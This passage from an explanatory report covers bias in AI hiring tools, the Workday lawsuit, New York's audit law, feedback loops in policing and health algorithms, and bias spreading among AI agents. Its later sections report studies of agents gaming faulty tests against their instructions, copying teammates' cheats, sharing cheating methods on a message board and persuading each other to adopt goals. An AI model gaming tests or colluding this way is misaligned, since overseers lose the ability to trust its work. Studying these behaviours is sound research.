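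In the transcripts, the AI drew out more information relevant to hiring, which may explain the result. Perhaps it covered its list of topics more consistently than a tired recruiter would. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview similarly, and those interviewed by the AI reported sex discrimination about half as often. When applicants could choose, 78 per cent picked the AI.

About 5 per cent of applicants ended the interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and about 7 per cent had technical problems. These were high-volume jobs with fairly standard interviews, so the benefit may be smaller for roles such as senior lawyer or primary school teacher.

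In the experiment, the AI collected information and people judged it, whereas the pymetrics system scored applicants and probably prevented many of them from reaching a human at all. An employer could get the benefits of an AI interviewer without letting AI reject anyone. But reviewing 70,000 interviews takes a lot of work, so a company that has automated its interviews will be tempted to automate its hiring decisions too.

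### Can applicants sue the software company?

The main legal test of automated hiring is *Mobley v. Workday*, in federal court in California. Workday, whose products include recruitment tools, says more than 11,500 organisations use its software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours.

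Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, which US law calls disparate treatment, but let the disparate-impact claims continue. Disparate impact means using a practice that looks neutral but harms one group more without sufficient justification. In 2024 she accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf.

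The plaintiffs cite testimony that employors received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If every application had the same one-in-13 chance, independent of the others, about one person in 3,000 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But someone with a 2 per cent chance at each job would have a 13 per cent chance of 100 straight rejections. A long run of rejections is a reason to examine the software, but it doesn't show that the software caused the rejections.

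The plaintiffs have won several rulings. In May 2025 Lin let them notify other applicants aged 40 or over, and more than 15,000 people have since joined the age claim. In January 2026, HR Dive reports, Workday argued that federal age law doesn't protect job applicants from disparate impact, as two appeals courts had held. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. She also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools in the state, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*.

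One plaintiff can also pursue a disability claim over her asthma and past cancer. HR Dive reports that she linked her rejections to screening based on medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. A test that changes only the names on CVs would miss this kind of bias, because a long illness may appear on a CV only as a gap.

Getting evidence has been harder. In May 2026 another judge ruled that Workday could withhold its bias-testing data because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*. The ruling protects companies that want honest legal advice, but it lets them keep unfavourable results from the people affected. The plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over don't include it.

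The plaintiffs asked in September to sue on behalf of much larger groups, defined by race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the existing age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, that recruiters make the decisions, and that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000 people. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections or silence from nearly 500 employers that didn't use the disputed features as from the 112 that did.

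That last comparison would be more convincing if the jobs and applicants were similar. Most applications fail at any employer, so a list of failures can't show whether the software made failure more likely. To find out, researchers would need the success rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

The pymetrics study could help either side. It shows that a vendor's tools can look fair on average while disadvantaging a group at particular positions. But if bias varies so much by position, Workday can argue that applicants to thousands of different jobs don't have enough in common to sue together. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

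### New York's audits

New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. Under Local Law 144, an independent auditor calculates impact ratios by race and sex. The audit does not have to cover age or disability. An employer can keep using a tool with a poor ratio if it publishes the result, though it may still face a discrimination claim.

Auditors may also use data that a vendor has collected from many employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's worked example appears to merge all the data. With that method, pymetrics would have reported a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants, which would have hidden the 82 positions with adverse impact. They recommend that auditors test each position separately.

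Few employers publish audits. Student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and found audit reports from 18. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports, which covered about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. Some of the others may not hire in New York or may use tools the law doesn't cover. But employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers a tool, so outsiders can't tell which employers are exempt and which are breaking the law.

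New York City has done little to check whether employers follow its AI hiring law. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

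### Federal retreat and European delay

The US government has largely stopped pursuing the kind of bias the pymetrics study found. In April 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC had backed Mobley earlier in his case and cited its own guidance on AI in hiring, but it later deleted that guidance. Wilson and Caliskan note that the EEOC had halted its disparate-impact investigations by November 2025.

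Disparate impact is still law despite the order, because Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Applicants can still sue, and the lawyer Gerald Maatman told CXM (2026) that in private cases the theory is "alive and well". But an applicant starts out knowing only that she was rejected, whereas the EEOC can demand an employer's records for everyone who applied.

The European Union's AI Act regulates hiring tools without waiting for proof of harm, classing software that filters applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Companies that make or use such software will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight, among other duties. An amendment has delayed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

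The same amendment gives companies broader legal permission to process personal data when they look for bias, which could help in cases like the pymetrics data, where most applicants' race was unknown. But the delay leaves applicants without the new protections for another 16 months, and software already on the market by the new date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for longer than one that launches a month later.

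## How biased decisions return as data and as human habits

Hiring software that learns from its own past choices gets no data on how the people it rejected would have performed. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change the data or people that shape its later outputs. Bias can grow in such a loop because past decisions determine what data gets recorded, or because people who work with a biased system pick up its biases.

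Almost all the evidence that bias grows this way comes from simulations and laboratory experiments. The main study of a system in real use examined a health algorithm and found a large bias, but didn't track it from year to year.

### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Some police forces use software that decides where to patrol from past crime records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn of coloured balls. Each ball is a recorded crime, red for one district and black for the other. Every day the force draws a ball, sends its officer to the matching district and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the force adds another ball of that colour, but it learns nothing about the other district.

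Suppose 100 patrols would find 10 crimes in North district or 11 in South. To match patrols to crime, a police force would send 11 of every 21 patrols, or 52.4 per cent, to South. In this simplified version of the model, the force makes 1,000 patrols a year. It divides them evenly in the first year, then according to the previous year's records.

| Year | Patrols sent to South | Crimes recorded in North | Crimes recorded in South |
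|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 52.4% | 48 | 58 |
| 11 | 72% | 28 | 79 |
| 25 | 91% | 9 | 100 |
| 50 | 99% | 1 | 109 |

In the second year the split is exactly right. But South now has more patrols as well as slightly more crime per patrol, so its lead in the records grows again. If s is South's share of patrols, then each year

new s/(1 − s) = 1.1 × old s/(1 − s)

This continues until South has nearly all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues prove that their urn model ends up the same way, however small the difference in crime.

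The drift can take a very long time, though, because the basic urn keeps every old record. If both districts started with 100 records, South would still get only about two-thirds of the patrols by the time North had 100,000 records. A force that discards old records drifts faster. In a simulation based on drug crime in Oakland, California, each ball had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing each day. The patrols converged on the busier of two neighbourhoods, although it should have received only 56.7 per cent of them.

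Even if the two districts have equal crime rates, the urn does not correct towards an equal split. The final split depends on the starting records and on luck in the early draws. If each district starts with one record, every split is equally likely, so one of two identical districts could end up with 90 per cent of the patrols and with records that seem to justify that share.

### Correcting for where the police looked

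Ensign and colleagues correct the bias by discarding a larger share of records from the places that police visit most. If South gets 90 per cent of patrols, the force ignores 90 per cent of the crimes its officers find there and 10 per cent of those they find in North. In 1,000 patrols, officers find 99 crimes in South and 10 in North. The force keeps about 9.9 and 9 of them, which restores the true ratio of 11 to 10. Dividing the crimes found in each area by the number of patrols there would give the same ratio. In a simulation of PredPol, a commercial policing program, the correction brought patrols back to roughly the right split, though they still varied a lot.

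Crimes reported by residents also help, because they don't depend on where officers go. In the example, if reports count as much as patrol findings, the paper's formula gives South 53.6 per cent of patrols in the long run, only about 1 point too many. For the two Oakland neighbourhoods, which differ more, the formula gives the busier one 59.9 per cent instead of 56.7.

This assumes that residents' reports reflect true crime rates. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that reporting varies between areas and that their correction might then fail. If people in North distrust the police and rarely call them, the outside data have their own bias.

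Hiring data need a similar correction. A company could look at the share of each university's hires who do well, rather than the number. But it would still have to hire a few people from every university, because no correction can show how a university's graduates would perform if none have been hired.

### A health algorithm that used spending to measure need

Data can also be biased because of what an organisation chooses to measure. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined software that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, such tools assessed about 200 million people a year. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at one large hospital between 2013 and 2015.

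The algorithm scored patients by their predicted cost, on the assumption that expensive patients need the most help. It didn't use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients. But Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had worse access to care, so they had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients had 3.8.

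The researchers estimated the effect by simulating the replacement of healthier white patients above that score with sicker Black patients below it, until those at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Doctors also helped decide who enrolled, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 per cent, and choosing the sickest at each score would have produced 26.9 per cent.

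Obermeyer and colleagues measured the bias at each score but didn't test whether it grew over time. It could grow through a loop in which a patient who gets too little care costs less, so she gets a low score, less help and another low score the next year. The loop could also run the other way for some patients. The extra help is meant to prevent expensive emergencies, so someone who receives it might cost less the next year and lose her high score. Researchers would need to follow the same patients' scores for several years to find out which effect is stronger.

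Whatever the answer, the remedy is to change what the algorithm predicts. When the researchers trained one algorithm to predict costs and another to predict chronic illness, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group with the first and 26.7 per cent with the second.

### Models that learn from other models

AI-generated text and images are now common online, so developers may train new models on the output of old ones. Suppose 80 per cent of the nurses in a model's training data are women. If 80 per cent of the nurses the model describes are also women, its output passes on the imbalance without increasing it. But if the model always picks the more common sex, every nurse it describes will be a woman. In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) found that the growth of bias is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data,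 as they do in the first case.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, trained chains of image classifiers, each on labels produced by the one before. Two of their datasets contained pictures of digits, coloured to create an advantaged group and a disadvantaged one. Accuracy on these fell by 10 to 15 per cent over 40 generations. On one dataset, the gap between how often the two groups received the favourable label grew by about 20 percentage points.

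The damage came faster when each generation also supplied the images for the next. With photographs of celebrities, the generated images became useless for training within five generations, and faces of one sex eventually disappeared.

A developer who compared each classifier only with its predecessor would have missed the decline. The classifiers looked almost 100 per cent accurate and nearly perfectly fair on that test, because their predecessors' answers contained the same mistakes.

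Real data greatly slowed the decline when they made up half the training set. Wyllie and colleagues also tried choosing training examples so that each group and label appeared equally often. This made the classifiers fairer on three of the four datasets, but not on the fourth, a set of faces, because the image generator produced too few adequate pictures of people who weren't white.

In a newer experiment, *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained a small language model on 27,752 human-written biographies of people in 28 professions, then on biographies it had generated itself. After each round of training, the model read real biographies and chose between two possible professions for each person. The table shows the typical gap, in percentage points, between its accuracy for men and for women.

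| Round of training on generated text | Same model, human-written openings | Same model, fully generated biographies | Restarted model, human-written openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 13.2 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 18.8 | 17.4 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 13.9 | 18.3 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 13.5 | 17.9 |

In the first of these versions, the model began 9 points better at recognising female nurses than male ones and finished 43 points better, even though people had written about half of the text in each biography. When the researchers restarted from the original model each round, the gap jumped immediately and then showed no clear trend.

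With fully generated biographies, the gap grew and then shrank almost to its starting size. This was hardly a recovery, because a bias can also fade when a model loses its general abilities. The model's score on a general knowledge test had fallen from 42 to 25 per cent, about what it would get by guessing.

The model had half a billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), far fewer than leading commercial models. Proskurina and colleagues warn that larger models and filtered training data could give different results.

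### How people pick up an AI's bias

People can absorb a bias from AI and apply it in their own judgements. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested this in experiments with 1,401 people. In one experiment, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether the faces were sadder or happier on average. The right answer was "sad" half the time, but people answered "sad" 53 per cent of the time. An image-recognition model trained on their answers did so 65 per cent of the time.

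The model exaggerated the bias because people's answers were inconsistent. When labels contain little useful information, a model can do best by always guessing the more common label. The researchers confirmed this by adding a 3-point bias towards "sad" to two other sets of labels. The model kept the bias at 3 points when the labels were otherwise correct, but answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random. This is similar to the model that makes every nurse a woman.

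Another 50 people then did the task with the biased model. For each answer, they gave their own, saw the model's and could change their minds. Before this, they had answered "sad" 49.9 per cent of the time. With the model, their first answers were "sad" 56.3 per cent of the time on average, and 61.4 per cent by the last block. They gave these first answers before seeing the model's judgement of the same faces, so they had learned the bias and weren't just copying.

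Bias didn't grow when people took the model's place. People who had seen others' answers were not significantly more biased than the people who gave them, and working with them didn't make the next group more biased. Part of the difference was that people trusted the AI more. They changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed with them, compared with 11 per cent when another person did. When the researchers presented the AI as a person, its users still became more biased, but by a smaller amount.

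Glickman and Sharot found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When they asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85 per cent of the results were white men. Participants chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing such pictures for 1.5 seconds each. The share of choices that went to white men rose from 32.4 to 38.2 per cent. It didn't rise among people who saw abstract patterns instead.

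The same process can improve people's judgement. In a task about moving dots, an accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. A biased algorithm shifted their answers by a comparable amount relative to where they started, but people thought it had influenced them less than the accurate one had. Relying on users to notice a biased system is therefore risky.

The researchers didn't test how long the effects lasted. The face experiment also completed the loop only once, from people to a model to new people, so it doesn't show whether a second model, trained on the new people's biased answers, would be even more biased.

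### When a reviewer follows biased advice

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a University of Washington experiment that tested whether people screening CVs would resist an AI's racial bias. It analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people about candidates for 16 occupations. Each participant saw five CVs and chose three people to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were Black, Hispanic or Asian men with similar qualifications, and one was unqualified. Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose both men from one group and one from the other.

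The table covers well-paid occupations. Its last three columns follow from the share of decisions in which people chose both white men.

| AI advice | Chose both white men | Each white candidate's chance of interview | Each other qualified candidate's chance | Lower chance divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 75% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Moderately favoured white men | 75% | 87.5% | 62.5% | 0.71 |
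| Recommended only white men | 90% | 95% | 55% | 0.58 |
| Recommended only the other men | 9% | 55% | 95% | 0.57 |

Without advice, people treated the groups almost equally. Moderately biased advice was enough to push the ratio below the four-fifths threshold that US regulators use.

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) quotes the study's lead author, Kyra Wilson, as saying that "unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases". Even when the bias was obvious, with the AI recommending only one group, people followed it about 85 to 90 per cent of the time. The advice often swayed even those who rated it as poor.

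One possible remedy was to have participants take an implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations, before screening candidates. This seemed to increase the selection of candidates who didn't fit racial stereotypes by about 13 per cent. But none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, so the evidence is weak.

The experiment probably overstates how readily a professional recruiter would follow biased AI advice. The four good candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and they would never have to work with the person they chose. The decision without AI also always came first, so the study can't show whether participants stayed biased after the advice stopped.

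Their choices could still bias future software. In a survey cited by the University of Washington, 80 per cent of organisations with AI hiring tools said a person reviewed applicants before they were rejected. If reviewers mostly approve what the AI suggests, the company's records will show human decisions that largely repeat the AI's. A new model trained on those records would learn the old model's bias, and the company might think the new model had learned from its best recruiters.

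### What agents with memories would change

None of these experiments tested an agent that collects its own data or keeps notes between tasks. Such an agent could repeat the feedback loop much faster. In the policing example, South's share of patrols reached 91 per cent after 24 updates, or 24 years if the force updates its plan annually. An agent that revised its notes every night could make 24 updates in less than a month. But each night would produce few results, so luck would matter more and the agent might settle on the wrong district.

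An agent may also choose where to look for information. Suppose a recruitment agent notes that its last three good candidates came from one website. If it then searches only that site, its notes will never show whether another site was better. The agent could also learn from a manager whose choices already follow its advice. Each time she accepts a suggestion, the agent records the choice as her preference and makes more suggestions like it.

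But agents could also make the correction easier. An agent can log every search, so its owner can divide the number of good candidates found on each site by the number of searches there. The owner can also require the agent to keep searching other sites. If the police force in the example split a tenth of its patrols evenly between the districts and used its records to assign the rest, South's share of patrols would level off at about 68 per cent instead of approaching 100. Dividing recorded crimes by patrols would remove most of the remaining error, and the evenly split patrols would ensure that there was always some data from North to correct.

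## How agents pass bias to one another

Agents can pick up biases from each other, just as people can pick them up from an AI. A company's agents may read one another's messages, drafts and notes, so a stereotyped answer from one can influence what the next one decides. This is separate from the case where several agents make the same mistake without communicating because they run on the same model.

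In laboratory experiments, stereotyped answers have spread between agents, and groups of agents have developed preferences that their members lacked when tested alone. No published study has tracked a social bias passing between agents in real use.

### A preference that no agent started with

The clearest demonstration is a guessing game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), played by a group of 24 copies of one language model. On each turn, two randomly chosen agents each pick a letter from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt lists its last five turns, with the letters both players chose and the points it earned. The prompt doesn't mention a group, so each agent only tries to match its current partner.

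With ten letters to choose from, most early guesses fail. Agents tend to repeat their letter after a match and switch after a failure, so a letter that gets slightly ahead produces more matches and spreads further. With three of the four models, the whole group settled on one letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

Some letters won far more often than others, though each would win equally often if the models treated all letters alike. To find out why, the researchers cut the list to Q and M and followed agents running on Llama 3.1.

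| Turn | Agents choosing M |
|---|---|
| First | 50.8% |
| Second | 48.7% |
| Third | 56.3% |

The first two figures are close enough to half that chance could explain the difference. The preference for M appeared on the third turn because of how the model responded to failure. Agents that had failed with M and then Q went back to M in 85 per cent of cases, while those that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45 per cent. Once M was slightly more common, agents that chose it matched more often, which made it more common still.

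In a sense, each agent had the preference all along but showed it only after certain experiences. A test that gives an agent one question and no history would miss it.

### How a minority overturns a convention

The researchers also tested how a settled convention breaks down. They started with groups in which every agent remembered only one letter, then added committed agents that always played the other. Each meeting with a committed agent fails, which pushes the partner towards the new letter. If this happens often enough, the new letter becomes the safer guess and the whole group switches.

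The share of committed agents needed varied widely between models. With one model, 2 per cent was enough, or one agent in a group of 48. With another it took 67 per cent, a majority. Llama 3.1 groups that started on the less favoured letter abandoned it without any committed agents. In comparable experiments with people, the threshold was about 25 per cent.

Committed agents, which never change their opinion, can shift a group's view, and the group may not switch back when they leave. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) gave groups of 50 agents a choice between two opinions and let each agent see all the others' choices. Agents running on Gemma 3, a Google model, usually settled on "gender self-identification" over "biological sex classification". The researchers added 35 agents that always chose "biological sex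 classification", then removed them, and the group kept that opinion. But when they tried to move a group away from renewable energy, it returned to its original view even after exposure to 225 committed agents.

The paper concludes that small numbers of hostile agents can permanently change a group's position, but 35 agents against 50 is not a small number. Few attackers could control that share of a company's agents, though a faulty software update might reach all the agents at once.

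### Why larger groups are more predictable

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) followed up on the letter game using pairs of words, many of them about people, such as "man" and "woman". The researchers recorded how four models respond to each of the 1,365 possible memories an agent can have in a two-word game, which let them simulate very large groups without running the models again.

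Groups sometimes strengthened a preference that single agents had, but they could also create or reverse one. A single GPT-4o agent was neutral between "White" and "African", while groups leaned towards "African". A single Llama agent preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". Although the four models started from almost the same point between "her" and "his", groups running on two of them settled on "her" and groups running on the other two settled on "his".

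Larger groups produced more predictable results, because chance matters less in a large group. As the researchers enlarged the GPT-4o groups, the share of groups that settled on "African" rose from 63 to 100 per cent. If each agent independently has a 55 per cent chance of choosing a word, a majority of 25 agents will choose it about 69 per cent of the time, but a majority of 1,001 agents will choose it 99.9 per cent of the time. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

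A company that tests ten agents together may therefore learn little about how a thousand will behave. But the agents in this game earned points for saying the same word, so a group that settles on "African" has not made a judgement about Africans.

### Stereotypes in teams of four

In *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested actual stereotypes with three sets of multiple-choice questions, BBQ, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet. The right answer to every question is that there isn't enough information. In an invented example, a pensioner and a student leave a bank, and the question is which of them forgot a PIN. An agent that names either person gives a biased answer.

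In the main tests, four copies of a model answered separately, then read one another's answers and reasons for up to four rounds. The researchers told the agents to cooperate, debate or compete, and in some tests also assigned each one a social group. These groups could conflict over the question, as the old and the young might in the bank example, or have no direct stake in it.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1-mini got through a BBQ question without any agent ending on a biased answer.

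| Set-up | Conflicting groups | Non-conflicting groups | No assigned groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 86.4% | 91.7% | 93.1% |
| Four cooperating | 84.3% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| Four debating | 77.6% | 88.0% | 92.8% |
| Four competing | 26.7% | 71.8% | 86.5% |

Competition between conflicting groups sharply reduced the share of questions answered without bias, while cooperation without assigned groups left it unchanged. Teams of four were scored more strictly than single agents, because one member's biased answer counted against the whole team. With conflicting groups, a lone agent gave a biased answer to 13.6 per cent of questions. Four such agents would therefore give biased answers to at most 54 per cent of questions, even if no two of them did so on the same question, leaving at least 46 per cent free of bias. The competing teams answered only 27 per cent without bias, so competition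 must have made the individual agents more biased. The stricter scoring alone could explain every other drop in the table.

Some of the damage may also come from the instruction to compete rather than from what the agents picked up from each other. In their written reasons, the agents defend their own group and dismiss other views.

Cooperation did some harm in weaker models. When agents had no assigned groups, it lowered the share of bias-free BBQ results from 66 to 60 per cent for a small Llama model and from 48 to 39 per cent for a small Qwen model. Agents showed less bias when they read fewer of the others' answers. In cooperating teams of five with conflicting groups, a larger Llama model stayed free of bias on 71 per cent of questions when each agent read all the others' answers, and on 84 per cent when the agents were linked in a chain.

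A developer can avoid the worst of these set-ups fairly easily. An insurer, for example, has no obvious reason to tell a claims agent that it represents old people, or to reward it for beating other agents. But some agents have to take sides, such as those negotiating for a tenant and a landlord, and their instructions may include their client's age or nationality.

The study's headline figures look much worse than most of the results in its table. According to its summary, communication can trigger up to 70 per cent new bias, spread bias to more than 80 per cent of agents and amplify stereotypes more than threefold. These are peaks across many models and set-ups, so they don't describe a typical team. The threefold increase came from the Qwen model in competition. A ratio like this can also look large when there was little bias to begin with. An increase from 2 biased answers to 6 is threefold,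 but it adds far fewer biased answers than a doubling from 40 to 80.

### When a slight preference becomes a consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, explains when a group will turn a slight preference into near-unanimity. The theory borrows its equations from the physics of magnets, in which atoms tend to line up with their neighbours. It predicts that a consensus emerges once

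λρN/T ≳ 1

where λ is how strongly agents conform, ρ is the share of the other agents whose answers each one sees, N is the number of agents and T is the randomness of their answers. In words, the pull of the other agents' answers has to outweigh the randomness in each agent's own.

Suppose an agent on its own picks one of two answers 52.5 per cent of the time. The table shows the share of agents in a large group that would choose that answer, calculated from Okawa's equation with invented values.

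| Round | λρN/T = 0.5 | λρN/T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 92.9% |
| 7 | 54.9% | 98.0% |

Below the threshold, the group is only slightly more one-sided than its members, but above it almost all the agents end up with the same answer. Real debates usually involve three to ten agents, and in groups that small the change is gradual.

Okawa tested the theory on several kinds of decision. In one test, agents decided whether Jane or John should get tasks such as management or support work. With little randomness, even a weak preference became nearly unanimous within a few rounds. In a more realistic test, ten agents built share portfolios and quickly agreed to concentrate on American companies.

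According to the formula, letting each agent see fewer answers or making answers more random could reduce bias. More randomness did reduce bias in Okawa's tests, but two customers with identical claims could then get different decisions. Another option is to mix models within a team. On a scale from −1 (all agents give one answer) to 1 (all give the opposite answer), single-model teams ended between −0.7 and 0.5, and mixed teams between −0.5 and 0.2.

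### Agreement without influence

Agents may agree because they influence each other, or simply because copies of one model share a preference.

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) tested three small models to separate the influence of neighbouring agents from each model's built-in preference for "yes" or "no". Each agent sat on a grid, saw its four neighbours' answers and chose its own. This preference explained far more of the agreement than the neighbours did. Okawa also found that DeepSeek conformed most and GPT models conformed little.

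The same problem affects studies of biased minorities. In *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network*, Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun (2026) had 50 Llama 3.2 agents discuss policies, with opinions measured on a scale from −2 to 2. When ten of the agents always strongly supported vaccine mandates, the other 40 moved 1.89 points towards that view on average. But the group still moved 0.66 points the same way when no agents had a fixed view, so about a third of the shift can't be attributed to the biased minority.

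Limiting what agents read from each other should help if the bias comes from conformity, but it won't if the agents share a preference from the start. In that case, the company needs a different model or better instructions.

### Cheating spreads among newer agents

Most of these experiments used models that are small or now outdated. The best evidence on newer agents is in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which is about cheating rather than social bias. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the plans in advance, which makes it harder to report only the results that support a theory.

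The agents got programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code would always fail it. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that could read earlier submissions, 94 per cent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, about a third of the agents who then saw one cheated too.

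Vaid also planted one cheater in each of several networks of 256 agents, where every agent saw the work of six neighbours. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent.

The effect depended heavily on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna, which most of the experiments used, copied cheats, as did several other models. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. The effect also weakened when a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes. On a new problem, 39 per cent of fresh agents cheated if their predecessor had seen a cheat, compared with 32 per cent if it had not.

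A social bias might not spread as easily as cheating. A teammate's cheat shows an agent that cheating is tolerated, and it also supplies working code for a test that honest code can't pass. A biased shortlist doesn't solve a problem like that for the agent that reads it, but it could still signal what the company wants. If a recruitment agent sees that managers accepted ten shortlists with nobody over 50 on them, it may leave older applicants off the eleventh. Nobody has run that experiment with agents like Vaid's.

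Other behaviour can also spread through ordinary messages. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes goals and ideas that agents persuade each other to adopt and save in shared files, where they remain after an agent's working memory is cleared. These goals and ideas did not spread to agents that had been explicitly warned about such ideas.

### What happens outside the laboratory

None of the experiments on stereotypes closely resembles a real workplace. Agents at work rarely answer multiple-choice questions about which of two strangers is to blame, and few have an assigned ethnicity. They write reports, search files and pass on partly finished work. This gives bias more ways to enter, but it also gives colleagues more facts to check it against. Results from a small Llama model may overstate the risk with a leading commercial agent, although Vaid's experiments suggest that using a newer model is not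 enough protection.

The closest thing to field evidence comes from Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *How Agents Represent Humans*, searched about 1.1 million Moltbook posts for generalisations about humans. Many described people as slow, unreliable or limited in their thinking. The share of generalisations that were negative stayed between about 40 and 46 per cent over time, with no clear sign of growing hostility. The study didn't test whether agents had picked up these views from each other, and it examined views of humans in general rather than of particular social groups.

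Researchers disagree about whether Moltbook agents influence each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) found that agents barely changed what they wrote in response to feedback or to the agents they talked to, and called this "interaction without influence". *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents, found that they adopted the norms of their communities and that hostile early posts led to more conflict in later replies. Both findings could be true if agents match the tone of a conversation without changing much afterwards.

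Moltbook may also be a poor guide to how agents behave when they have to work together. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) classed 89 per cent of the comments on Moltbook as shallow and found that only 4 per cent of interactions were reciprocal. An agent that posts a remark and leaves has little reason to revise its position, whereas an agent that must finish a report another agent started has to read that agent's work.

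There is some evidence that bad behavior can spread among agents doing real tasks, but again it isn't about social bias. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents at an AI company shared ways to cheat through a message board. It is unclear how much the board influenced them, because agents probably wouldn't have found it unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

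## Who is most exposed to agents, and who has the better one

Agents can widen the gaps between social groups even if no agent makes a prejudiced judgement. Some groups do more of the work that agents could take over, and some people can afford better agents than others. Agents that act for shops and employers may also favour people who use AI. Most of the evidence for these effects comes from simulations, while the best evidence from real workplaces shows that AI helps less skilled workers most.

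### Whose work is exposed

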